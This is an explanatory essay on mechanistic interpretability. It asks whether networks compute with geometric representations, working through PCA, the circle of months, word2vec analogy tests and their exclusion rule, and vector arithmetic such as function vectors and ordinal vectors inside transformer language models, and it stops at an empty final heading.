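# Do neural networks compute with the geometry of their representations?

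## What it means to say that a network computes geometrically

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another, mostly by multiplying and adding. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the multipliers (the network's weights), adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs are right. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the input is a piece of text and the output is a probability for every word that might come next. The lists of numbers in between have no labels, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what they stand for and how the network gets from one to the next.

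A list of numbers is also a point in a space, with one coordinate for each number. Researchers who plot the points for related inputs often find a pattern. In language models the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order, and the years of history lie along a smooth curve. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a May 2026 essay from the interpretability research company Goodfire, collects many such examples, including a genomic model in which the whole tree of life lies on one complicated surface. Mathematicians call such a smooth curve or surface a manifold. The network may work out dates by moving around the circle of months, but the plot alone doesn't show that it does.

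### Vectors, lengths and angles

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. A vector of two numbers can be drawn on a sheet of paper as a point, or as an arrow from the origin to that point, and most of the geometry needed for larger spaces already appears in this case. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) build vectors for words by counting how often certain other words appear nearby in Wikipedia. If we keep only the counts for "computer" and "pie", in that order, the vector for "digital" is (1670, 5), "information" is (3325, 5) and "cherry" is (2, 442). The arrows for "digital" and "information" lie almost along the "computer" axis, while the arrow for "cherry" lies almost along the "pie" axis.

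The length of an arrow follows from Pythagoras: square the coordinates, add them, take the square root. "Information" is about twice as long as "digital", but length in this scheme largely tracks how common a word is, so the angle is the better guide to meaning. To get the angle one first needs the dot product (or inner product), which comes from multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. For "digital" and "information" that is 1670 × 3325 + 5 × 5 = 5,552,775. Dividing by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the arrows, or cosine similarity:

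cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It is almost exactly 1 for "digital" and "information", and about 0.006 for "cherry" and "information". When Jurafsky and Martin include a third count, for "data", the two cosines become 0.996 and 0.018. The same formula works for any number of coordinates.

A subspace is a flat part of a space that passes through the origin, such as a line on a sheet of paper or a plane in a room. Since nobody can draw thousands of dimensions, researchers choose a plane and look at the shadow the points cast on it. They usually choose the plane using principal component analysis (PCA). Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, define the first principal component as the direction along which the data vary most. The next is the direction,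 at right angles to the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

Four points illustrate how PCA works: (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their variance is 5 along each axis, so neither axis is more informative. But the variance is 9 along the diagonal through (3, 3) and 1 along the other diagonal, so PCA picks the first. Keeping only each point's position along that line preserves nine tenths of the variance.

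### From a sentence to a prediction

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which operate on vectors throughout. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the open model that Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, has 28 layers, and its vectors have 3,584 coordinates.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and whatever the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel, since it does no processing itself.

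A layer adds to the stream twice. The first addition comes from attention, which carries information between positions. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" refers to the chicken, so the vector at "it" should include information from "chicken". If the last word were "wide", the information should come from "road" instead. Most current models process text left to right, however, so the vector at "it" cannot yet reflect the last word. An attention head multiplies each stream vector by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token so far, rescales these scores and converts them into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to sum the values, and another matrix maps the result back to the width of the stream.

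The feed-forward part, or MLP, makes the other addition to the stream, working on each position separately. It has 18,944 neurons per layer in Qwen2.5-7B. In the textbook version, a neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its own weight vector, adds a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. It then adds its own output vector to the stream, scaled by the result. Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 use a gated variant, in which each neuron computes two dot products, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies it by the other. After the last layer, a final matrix uses the stream vector to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities.

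### Three claims under one name

The claim that a network "computes geometrically" can mean several things. One of them is trivially true, because every layer is a geometric map. Matrices rotate, stretch and flatten the space, neurons divide it along flat boundaries, and attention heads compare vectors by length and angle. This is true of every transformer, including one with random weights that outputs gibberish, so it cannot explain how a particular network gets an answer right.

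A more substantial claim is that the activations for some concept (the vectors that the network holds at a given layer) form a shape that mirrors the concept's structure. The twelve months, for example, form a circle. This could easily have been false, because a model could still tell the months apart if their activations were scattered arbitrarily across thousands of dimensions. Goodfire attributes the circle to the training text, where January appears in much the same contexts as December and February, and less often in those of June.

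The claim about the algorithm is stronger: the network gets its answer by an operation on that shape. Goodfire's essay compares this with ordinary software, where data structures hold information and operators such as "read" and "write" turn them into new ones. The essay argues that it would be hard to understand a sorting program without knowing what bits are.

Knowing how data are arranged does not establish how a program uses them. A list in memory may be in alphabetical order, which makes a fast search possible, but the program may still scan it from the top every time.

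Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* concludes that networks both store geometric representations and compute with them. On the weakest reading, this is true of any transformer, and it is easy to confuse that reading with the strong one. Goodfire means the strong one and supports it with experiments on a particular model, which is the kind of evidence it needs.

### Does the network turn a dial?

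Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) open *Arithmetic in the Wild* by asking, "Does structure in representations imply structure in computation?" They test this in Llama-3.1-8B with prompts such as "what month is six months after August?"

We can do the calculation on a dial by placing month number m at an angle of 30° × m. August, the eighth month, is then at 240°. Adding six months is a half turn, or 180°, which gives 420°. That is a full circle plus 60°, the angle for February. In coordinates, the half turn moves August from (−0.5, −0.87) to February's position at (0.5, 0.87).

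A transformer could do this, though not with a single fixed matrix, which would turn every month by the same angle. Here the angle has to come from another word in the question, "six". The network must therefore combine two angles, a for the month and b for the offset, and the school formula for that involves products:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Gated neurons can compute products. Small transformers trained only on clock-style addition also provide a precedent, because they compute with periodic quantities. Feucht and colleagues call a similar method in language models a natural hypothesis.

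But other methods give February too. The network could hold a table with an entry for each of the 144 pairs of a month and an offset from one to twelve. Or it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 back into a month. The circle might be sitting in the activations in all of these cases. To get from the circle to the dial one needs four premises:

1. The shape is there.
2. It is a fact about the network, and not about the coordinates or the plotting method.
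3. Later layers depend on it.
4. What later layers do to it is the operation that one would expect from the shape.

A claim that the shape is present has to specify where, because each activation occurs at a specific layer and token position. A circle at the word "August" can help the model produce its answer at the end of the question only if attention carries the relevant information there.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no "privileged basis". If we rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So a month's high value on coordinate 1,207 means little. Rotation does preserve lengths, angles and shapes such as circles.

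The plotting method can mislead more easily. Dyer and Kording, discussing Shinn's work on brain recordings, explain that PCA produces wave-like components from almost any data that vary smoothly, and that plots of one such component against another often look meaningful. They show three datasets with identical principal components: a single cloud, several overlapping clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. Suppose the network stored only that neighbouring months are alike, with December next to January, and that the likeness faded evenly with distance round the year. PCA would draw a circle. The circle would reflect a real but fairly modest fact about the activations, and would not show whether the network computes by rotation.

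Researchers can test whether later layers depend on the shape by changing the activation and watching the output. Engels, Michaud and colleagues did this with circles in language models in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They moved the model's hidden state along the circle, the output changed predictably, and they concluded that the circle is causal. Goodfire's essay describes a simpler case, a small model that predicts the next picture of a car in a valley from the current picture and a push to the left or right. The activations for the car's position lie along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line instead, the picture became garbled or the car jumped.

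These are good reasons to believe that the networks use the information on the curve, but much weaker evidence about what operation they perform on it. The car experiment does not show how the model combines position, momentum and push to find where the car goes next. In the months task, suppose a researcher shifts the activation from August to September and the answer changes from February to March. A dial, the table and ordinary addition would all produce that result.

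Researchers can tell the methods apart by their intermediate steps. Six months and eighteen months after August are both February, so a network that uses a dial ends at the same point in both cases and need not distinguish them along the way. A network that adds numbers starts from 8 for August and passes through 14 in one case and 26 in the other, and researchers can look for that difference in the middle layers.

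Researchers disagree about how much the shapes help with this last step. Goodfire's researchers hold that "geometric structures are the data structures of neural networks", so nobody can fully understand the computation without them. Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen compares numbers largely along straight directions, even though the numbers lie on a curve. They question whether a detailed account of the geometry necessarily makes the computation easier to find. The two groups overlap, since Thomas Fel of Goodfire is an author of both works, and both accept that the shapes exist. Goodfire is also more cautious in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, which grants that the geometry of a model's activations and the geometry of its behaviour "need not align at all", and that the study of how one drives the other has only just begun.

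## Word analogies as vector sums

The best-known geometric pattern in a neural network, the word analogy, predates the transformer. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the closest word to the result, excluding those three, is "queen". Mikolov and two co-authors reported sums like this in 2013, in the vectors of an early language model. The same sums soon appeared in word2vec, a much simpler program by Mikolov's group at Google, and most later research on them concerns word2vec.

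### What word2vec learns

Word2vec learns an embedding for each word from a large body of text. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, reported good embeddings after less than a day of training on 1.6 billion words. Theorists mostly analyse word2vec's skip-gram model with negative sampling, a training shortcut that Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) described in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*.

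The skip-gram model slides a window along the text and collects pairs of neighbouring words. With a window of two words on each side, "the old king wore a crown" gives "king" four partners: "the", "old", "wore" and "a". For every real pair the program also makes up k false ones by drawing partners at random, and its task is to tell the real pairs from the false. Each word has two vectors, w for when it is the word in the middle and c for when it is the neighbour. The model's probability that a pair is real depends only on their dot product:

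P(real) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c))

A dot product of zero means the pair is equally likely to be real or false. Training adjusts the vectors until real pairs have high dot products and false pairs have low ones. Users then generally discard the c vectors and keep the w vectors. The network has no attention and no layers between the embedding and the output.

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products the training aims at. Suppose a pair occurs 60 times in the text, and that chance alone would put the two words together 20 times. With five false pairs for every real one, the program meets this pair as a false example about 100 times. The best it can do is give odds of 60 to 100, which takes a dot product of log(60/100), or −0.51. In general the target is

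w · c = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ] − log k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is zero when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and it is log 3 in the example. So word2vec in effect compresses an enormous table of PMI values, with a row for each word and a column for each neighbour, into vectors of a few hundred coordinates. The fit can't be perfect, and most of the error falls on rare pairs because frequent ones count for more in training.

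### How the analogy test works

The geometry behind the test comes from cognitive scientists, who proposed long ago that the four words of an analogy form a parallelogram (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017, *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*). The vector from "man" to "woman" should then equal the vector from "king" to "queen".

To answer a question of the form "a is to a* as b is to what?", the solver computes b − a + a* and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Mikolov's group wrote a test set of 19,544 such questions covering 14 relations, half about meaning (Athens and Greece, boy and girl) and half about grammar (banana and bananas, amazing and amazingly). In *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) trained word2vec on Wikipedia and got 62.7% of the questions right, choosing each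 answer from a vocabulary of nearly 190,000 words. Accuracy was 91% for the capitals of well-known countries but only 15% for currencies.

They also pointed out that the sum is less mysterious than it looks. If all the vectors have length one, the winner is simply the word x with the highest value of

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*)

The solver picks the word with the highest score, which is its similarity to b plus its similarity to a* minus its similarity to a. One large similarity can outweigh the others and produce a wrong answer. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", the solver returned "Mosul" when it used vectors that Levy and Goldberg built directly from word counts. Mosul scored 0.244 for Baghdad + 0.031 for England − 0.031 for London = 0.244. Iraq scored 0.206 + 0.049 − 0.038 = 0.217. Iraq is more similar to England than Mosul is, since Iraq and England are both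 countries, but that difference is too small to offset Mosul's greater similarity to Baghdad. Multiplying the similarities to Baghdad and England, then dividing by the similarity to London, puts Iraq ahead. This change raised word2vec's accuracy to 66.7%.

Levy and Goldberg tried a different scoring rule, which picks the word whose offset from b points in the same direction as the offset from a to a*, regardless of its distance from b. Accuracy on the same questions fell to 14.5%, although the rule should work rather well if word pairs with the same relation have parallel offsets. Their explanation is that a search from "king" by direction alone finds feminine words that need not be royal. The ordinary test avoids this because it also favors words close to b, so it is unclear how much of its score is due to closeness.

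### What happens without the exclusion rule

The standard test excludes the three words in the question as possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, lifted that rule. The nearest word to the sum was then b itself (king, in the example king minus man plus woman) in 93% of cases and a* (woman) in another 5%.

Linzen then tried solvers that ignore the offset. One that returns the nearest neighbour of b got 70% of the plurals right, because the nearest word to a noun is often its plural, as with "banana" and "bananas". Even a solver that moved in the *opposite* direction to the offset got 45% of the plurals. If the offsets are consistent, reversing the questions should make no difference. But accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, and from 69% to 17% for American cities and states. Some of the drop for cities and states is unavoidable,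 since many cities share one state.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, ran a larger and harder test, with 98,000 questions on 40 relations. Without the exclusion rule, b was again the usual answer. With the rule, accuracy was lower when the right answer was farther from the words in the question. Their explanation is that the offset is typically too short to move far from b, so the method can find only words already near b. The rule can also exclude the right answer, as it does with "white" in "snow is to white as sugar is to what?"

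Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, tested Mikolov's original questions with and without the rule, using the widely shared vectors that Google trained on news. Without the rule, accuracy fell from 74% to 21%, and from 75% to 47% for the multiplicative version. The first drop is smaller than in Linzen's test, which used different vectors, but it is still most of the score.

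Nissim and colleagues were mainly interested in the use of the test to detect social bias. Researchers had run the query "he is to doctor as she is to what?" on the same vectors, got "nurse", and cited this as proof of sexism in the embedding. But the software excluded the query's own words from the answers, so "doctor" was impossible. When Nissim and colleagues removed the restriction, the answer was "doctor". They stress that word embeddings do contain human prejudices, which other methods measure better. They also describe a research team that accidentally ran a query backwards and still found, further down the list of answers, words that seemed to confirm the bias it was looking for.

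A fair reply is that a person asked "man is to woman as king is to what?" wouldn't say "king" either. Linzen grants this, but notes that ruling out "king" then becomes part of the solver, so the test no longer measures only the arrangement of the vectors. The offset does improve accuracy. In the vectors that Linzen examined most closely, the full sum averaged 60%, against about 24% for the nearest neighbour of b, and it beat the simpler solvers in every category. These results suggest that approximate parallelograms exist for some relations, and that the headline accuracy overstates how exact they are.

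### Why there are parallelograms at all

Word2vec produces parallelograms even though nobody trained it to. The usual explanation, which Lee (2015) sets out in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, starts from the words found near each word of an analogy. The ratio of how likely a neighbouring word is near "man" to how likely it is near "woman" is about the same as its ratio for "king" and "queen". For "sleep", both ratios are about 1. For "dress", both are far from 1 but still about equal. Because logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences, the row for "king" minus the row for "queen" in the PMI table roughly equals the row for "man" minus the row for "woman".

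If the regularities behind word analogies are already in the word counts, vectors built directly from those counts should solve analogies without a neural network. Levy and Goldberg found that vectors built from PMI values scored 68.2% with the multiplicative rule, slightly better than word2vec. With the plain sum, they scored 45.1%, well below word2vec. Levy and Goldberg concluded that word2vec preserves regularities that were already in the counts.

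A further question is why the regularities survive when a few hundred coordinates replace a table with thousands of columns. Arora and colleagues made the first rigorous attempt to explain this in 2016, using a model in which a topic drifts slowly through a space and makes nearby words more likely to appear. Their proof needs word vectors that spread evenly in all directions. In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst objected that real word vectors generally don't. They assumed instead that the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly, and proved, under some further technical conditions, that the distance between two words then depends only on a co-occurrence statistic, PMI plus the log of the pair's joint probability. An analogy holds if and only if this statistic is equal on opposite sides of the parallelogram and the four words lie in one plane.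 As the theory predicts, accuracy was lower for relations in which the statistic varied more from pair to pair (a correlation of −0.70). They also attribute some failures to word pairs that rarely occur together. Accuracy was 95.4% for well-known capitals, which typically occur near their country's name thousands of times in Wikipedia, but 9.2% for currencies, which typically do so 19 times.

In *Analogies Explained*, Allen and Hospedales (2019) found the statistic poorly motivated and based their own proof on paraphrase, the idea that "king" and "woman" together should have the same neighbours as "queen" and "man" together. They split the difference between the sum and "queen" into one error for an imperfect paraphrase and others for statistical dependence between the words in each pair. The proof shows which errors have to be small for an analogy to work, but not why they should be small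 in ordinary language.

### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) give a reason for this in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. They borrow an idea from psychology, that people characterise a word by a list of features. In their model, a word is a list of d attributes, such as royal or not royal and feminine or masculine, each with the value +1 or −1. Every combination of values is a word, so the model has 2^d words.

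Each attribute affects a word's company independently of the others. The probability that words i and j occur together is therefore a product:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × f₁ × f₂ × … × f_d

In the simplest case, where both values of every attribute are equally common, the factor for an attribute is 1 + s if the two words have the same value and 1 − s if they differ. Here s is the attribute's strength, a number between 0 and 1. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so in the ratio of their chances of occurring near "dress", every factor except the one for gender cancels. The ratio is the same for "man" and "woman", which also differ only in gender.

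Next, divide by P(i)P(j) and take logarithms, which gives the PMI. The product becomes a sum with one term per attribute. Each term has only two possible values, one for agreement and one for disagreement. If a and b are the two words' values of the attribute, the term can be written as δ + γab, where

γ = ½ log [ (1 + s) / (1 − s) ]

and δ is a constant. Adding up the attributes gives

PMI(i, j) = constant + γ₁a₁b₁ + γ₂a₂b₂ + … + γ_d a_d b_d

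The part after the constant is a bilinear form, and it can be written as a dot product. If each word has a vector with coordinates √γ₁a₁, √γ₂a₂ and so on, the dot product of any two words' vectors equals that part exactly. The whole table of 2^d rows can therefore be reproduced with d coordinates per word, plus one for the constant.

Each coordinate depends on a single attribute. Changing a word from masculine to feminine moves its vector by the same step whatever its other attributes are, so the vectors of the four words in an analogy form a parallelogram. Korchinski and colleagues describe such embeddings as affine in the attributes, meaning a fixed starting point plus a fixed step for each attribute. This holds even when one value of an attribute is more common than the other, and for any mixture of attribute strengths.

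They tested the theory on Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and Mikolov's 19,544 analogy questions. Embeddings made from the logarithms solved more analogies than embeddings made from the raw ratios, and their accuracy levelled off as the number of coordinates grew. Both results fit the model. In an artificial language with eight attributes, embeddings made from the logarithms were perfectly accurate with eight or more coordinates. The analogies also held in an artificial language with twelve attributes after the researchers added noise and deleted 85% of the words.

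Chiang and colleagues found in 2020 that word2vec's analogies persist even without sentences that contain both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Korchinski and colleagues blanked out the matching pairs in the Wikipedia table, one relation at a time and then all together, and accuracy hardly fell. In the model, this is because few entries in the table link matching pairs. With eight attributes, there are 256 words and 65,536 entries, only 256 of which link a word to its opposite in gender. The position of "king" on the gender axis depends on its co-occurrence with every other word, so removing its entry with "queen" makes little difference.

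The model is a great simplification, as they say. It ignores that words like "bank" have several meanings, and that some attributes make sense only for words that already have another. They also don't identify the attributes of any real word, so the support from Wikipedia is indirect: the model's consequences hold there. Their formula for accuracy allows any word in the vocabulary as the answer, and they don't mention excluding the question words, so their scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones. This is still the most satisfying of the explanations, because it doesn't require the vectors to be evenly spread and it derives the equal ratios that earlier arguments had to assume.

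### An example with two attributes

Suppose royalty has strength 0.6 and gender has strength 0.2. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and differ in gender, so by the product rule they occur together 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as often as they would by chance. "King" and "woman" differ in both, so their ratio is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

For royalty, γ is ½ log(1.6/0.4) = 0.69, and its square root is 0.83. For gender, γ is ½ log(1.2/0.8) = 0.20, with a square root of 0.45. That puts "king" at (0.83, −0.45), "man" at (−0.83, −0.45) and "woman" at (−0.83, 0.45). King minus man plus woman is

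(0.83 + 0.83 − 0.83, −0.45 + 0.45 + 0.45) = (0.83, 0.45)

which is exactly where "queen" is. The constant in the PMI formula is the same for every word and doesn't affect this.

The logarithm is essential here. To reproduce the raw ratios exactly, each word needs an extra coordinate for the product of royalty and gender, which is +0.35 for "man" and "queen" and −0.35 for "king" and "woman". On that coordinate, "king" − "man" + "woman" is −1.04, far from the +0.35 of "queen".

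So far the sum lands on "queen" without an exclusion rule. But real words have more to them than shared attributes. "King", for example, also occurs near the names of chess pieces and near "Martin Luther". We can crudely model this by giving each word a private component, of length one and at right angles to everything else. The sum now contains the private components of "king" and "woman", and that of "man" with a minus sign, but not that of "queen".

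| Word | Royalty | Gender | Squared distance from the sum, shared attributes only | Squared distance with private components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.83 | −0.45 | 0.81 | 2.81 |
| queen | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0 | 4.00 |
| woman | −0.83 | 0.45 | 2.77 | 4.77 |
| man | −0.83 | −0.45 | 3.58 | 9.58 |

The nearest word is now "king", as in Linzen's experiment. Cosine similarity also ranks "king" (0.55) above "queen" (0.33). The shared part of the parallelogram still closes exactly.

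The example also shows why the exclusion rule works so well. Any word outside the question is at a squared distance of at least 4 from the sum, because its private component and the three in the sum are all at right angles. "Queen" is at exactly 4, so it is the closest word once the three question words are excluded. Without the rule, it would be closest only if the private components were shorter than about 0.64 or the gender attribute had a strength above 0.46. The low scores without the rule are therefore compatible with a consistent gender direction, but they show that the difference along it is small compared with everything else that distinguishes words.

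### The researcher does the sum

The researcher, not word2vec, subtracts "man" from "king" and does the rest of the arithmetic. The researcher or the software then discards the first few candidates and picks the nearest remaining word. During training, word2vec takes the dot product of one word's vector with one neighbour's, and afterwards it is a file of vectors. It doesn't take three words as input, and it has no component that adds embeddings.

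The analogies are therefore good evidence for the claim about structure, with the reservations above about how exact it is. They are not evidence for or against the claim about the algorithm, because word2vec has no later layers that could depend on the parallelogram or operate on it. Levy and Goldberg's count vectors show this even more clearly, since they solve about as many analogies as word2vec does and are just a table of statistics.

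If the word vectors form a parallelogram, so that "queen" equals king − man + woman, then the scores word2vec gives to neighbouring words follow the same sum. The dot product of "queen" with "dress" equals that of "king" with "dress", minus that of "man" with "dress", plus that of "woman" with "dress". But word2vec computes the score for "queen" and "dress" directly from those two vectors, without using the other three. A transformer adds vectors together at every layer, so it could in principle perform such a sum itself.

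## Vector addition inside language models

Every layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so a model could turn a representation of "Poland" into one of "Warsaw" by adding the vector that leads from countries to their capitals.

Any change to a vector can be written as an addition, however, so addition alone is weak evidence that the model computes with geometry. Suppose a feed-forward layer has only memorised a table of capitals. When the residual stream holds Poland, the layer outputs Warsaw − Poland, and the sum is Warsaw. The more interesting claim is that the layer adds nearly the same vector for Poland, China and France. Researchers can test this by taking the vector the layer adds on one country's prompt and adding it on another's.

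### From Poland to Warsaw

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied vector arithmetic mostly in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. They gave the model one worked example of a country and its capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. At each layer, they applied the model's final matrix to the unfinished stream vector to get a provisional prediction. The top word was "Poland" just before the feed-forward part of layer 19, then "Warsaw" from just after it to the end.

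They saved the vector that this feed-forward part had added and tested it on a prompt unrelated to capitals, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model normally continues this prompt with "China". When they replaced the feed-forward outputs of the last several layers with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the model's top prediction. The saved vector came from a prompt about Poland, so the link between China and Beijing must come from somewhere else, such as the arrangement of the word vectors.

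Across all the countries, the vector raised the right capital from about tenth place to third on average, and to first place in 21.3% of cases. A vector for capitalising words put the right answer first in 53.5% of cases, and one for the past tense did so in 7.8%. These scores are fairly impressive for a vector taken from a single prompt, in a model that chooses among some 50,000 tokens, though they would be poor for a method of answering questions. The most common failure, seen in about 37% of the countries, was that the vector had little effect. Sometimes the model gave a wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

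Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations. The geometry gives a reason to expect this, because adding the same vector to two points leaves the distance between them unchanged, so no single vector can move both France and Monaco to "French". The effect was also weaker in a larger model, GPT-J, except for capitalising. The mechanism seems not to operate when the answer is already in the prompt. In the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, removing 24 feed-forward parts cut accuracy by 17% when the model only had to copy a color word from the prompt, but by 73% when it also had to capitalise the word.

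### Which relations are linear

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried a more general operation. Let s be the stream vector at the end of a subject such as "Miles Davis", taken from a middle layer, and let o be the late vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". For each relation (here, "plays the instrument") they approximated everything the model does in between as

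o ≈ βWs + b

where W is a matrix, b is a fixed vector and β is a constant that makes up for W's tendency to understate changes. Plain addition is the special case in which βW leaves s as it is. They didn't train W. They measured how o responds to tiny changes in s and averaged the result over eight examples.

They tested 47 relations in GPT-J. For 48% of them, the map gave the same top word as the model for a majority of subjects. Plain addition did clearly worse. One advantage of a matrix is that it can discard information. For example, it can keep what s encodes about Miles Davis's instrument and drop his birthplace, whereas adding a vector to s keeps both.

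The map also did badly when the researchers applied it to the subject's embedding, before the early layers had run. Those layers evidently look up facts about Miles Davis and write them into the stream, and the linear step then selects one, so even a relation that looks linear depends on an earlier lookup. For the relation between a company and its CEO, no linear method matched GPT-J's answers more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies.

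To check that the model relies on the linear structure, Hernandez and colleagues inverted the map to find the change to s that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar". They then applied that change and let the model continue. These edits generally worked for relations where the map predicted well (a correlation of 0.84).

The same unevenness persists in newer models. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that the linear map agreed with OLMo-3-7B's own answers 87.5% of the time for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. They then tried to predict such scores without mentioning the relation. They put each subject into the neutral phrase "{} is known for", built a linear readout of what the model was ready to produce next, and checked how highly this readout ranked the model's own answer to the original question,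 right or wrong. Over 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the linear map's score. A relation apparently looks linear when the early layers have already made its answer prominent, which they do for capitals and rarely for fathers.

Some high scores are easy to get, though. A map from first names to genders has only two possible answers. For people's universities, the map only had to match the model's first token, which was "University" for 54 of 91 people.

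The original analogy sums also depend on selecting the right part of the activations. The residual stream at "boat" encodes that the word is lower case and begins with b, as well as what a boat is. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) argues that king − man + woman works in a language model's activations only after the researcher restricts them to a subspace for meaning.

### Vectors that set a task

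Other vectors specify which task the model should do. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) used prompts that listed examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new word. The researchers recorded each attention head's average output on these prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the examples to obscure the task, and restored the recorded outputs one head at a time to see which most helped the model answer correctly. In GPT-J, they added up the average outputs of the ten heads, out of 448, that helped most. This sum is the function vector for the task.

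Adding the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through GPT-J, with no examples in the prompt, raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, average accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Both results cover only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt contains ten examples.

A function vector for opposites can't be an offset like the one from man to woman, because hot + v = cold and cold + v = hot together imply that v is zero. The vector must act more like an instruction that later layers carry out. Consistent with this, Todd and colleagues found that adding a function vector in the late layers, where little computation remains, had little effect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which covers 12 tasks and six models, reports that function vectors worked best on tasks the model could already partly do without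 them, so they redirect existing abilities rather than teach new ones.

Function vectors do form parallelograms of a sort. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might copy the first item, copy the last, or name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues combined the vectors for these tasks to get one for a fourth, naming the capital of the last item:

last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

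The composed vector gave the correct answer 60% of the time, compared with 32% for the model with ten examples and 15% for a function vector extracted in the normal way. But a similar sum for translating the last item into French gave the correct answer only 6% of the time, compared with 45% for the model with examples.

### One step for every word, or a different one for each

If a language model applied context by adding a fixed vector, a given context would shift every word's activation by that same vector. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured these shifts for about 1,000 words in models from six families. They compared each word's activation in a neutral sentence ("Thinking of the following concept") with its activation in sentences that drew attention to, for example, its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes.

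The steps differed a good deal from word to word, and the first principal component accounted for only 7% to 15% of their variance. But the spread that Hu and colleagues report implies that a typical step lies about 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, while unrelated steps in so many dimensions would be at nearly 90. One vector is therefore a usable approximation, though it leaves out a lot. Steps for abstract words lay further from the average direction than steps for concrete words. The differences between words were also similar across models. The researchers could predict a word's step in one model, better than a baseline, from a weighted average of other words' steps in that model, with the weights taken from a different model.

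The steps are much more uniform when the context selects a position. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists of facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", and compared the stream at the end of a question about Petra with the stream at the end of one about Freya. Averaged over many lists with other names and foods, the difference is what Zhou calls an ordinal vector. The hypothesis is that the stream in the middle-to-late layers is approximately

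context + address

where the address depends only on whether the question is about the first fact, the second, and so on.

In two-fact lists with new names, the model's own internal change from one question to the other pointed almost the same way as the ordinal vector, with average cosines of 0.88 to 0.93 in three models. When Zhou swapped the two facts, the direction reversed. In new lists of four facts, adding the vector to the question about Petra should make the model answer with Freya's food. Such edits worked in 84.1% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% in Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, while random vectors of the same length worked in at most 0.01%. The step from the first fact to the second plus the step from the second to the third almost exactly equals the step from the first to the third.

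The ordinal vector doesn't encode any food, however. Adding it changes which fact the model looks up, and the answer comes from the list. The addition also works only within a limited range of layers. In one test on Gemma, it succeeded 44.3% of the time at layer 22 and never at layer 23, by which point the residual stream has begun to carry the answer itself.

### How a sum can keep track of order

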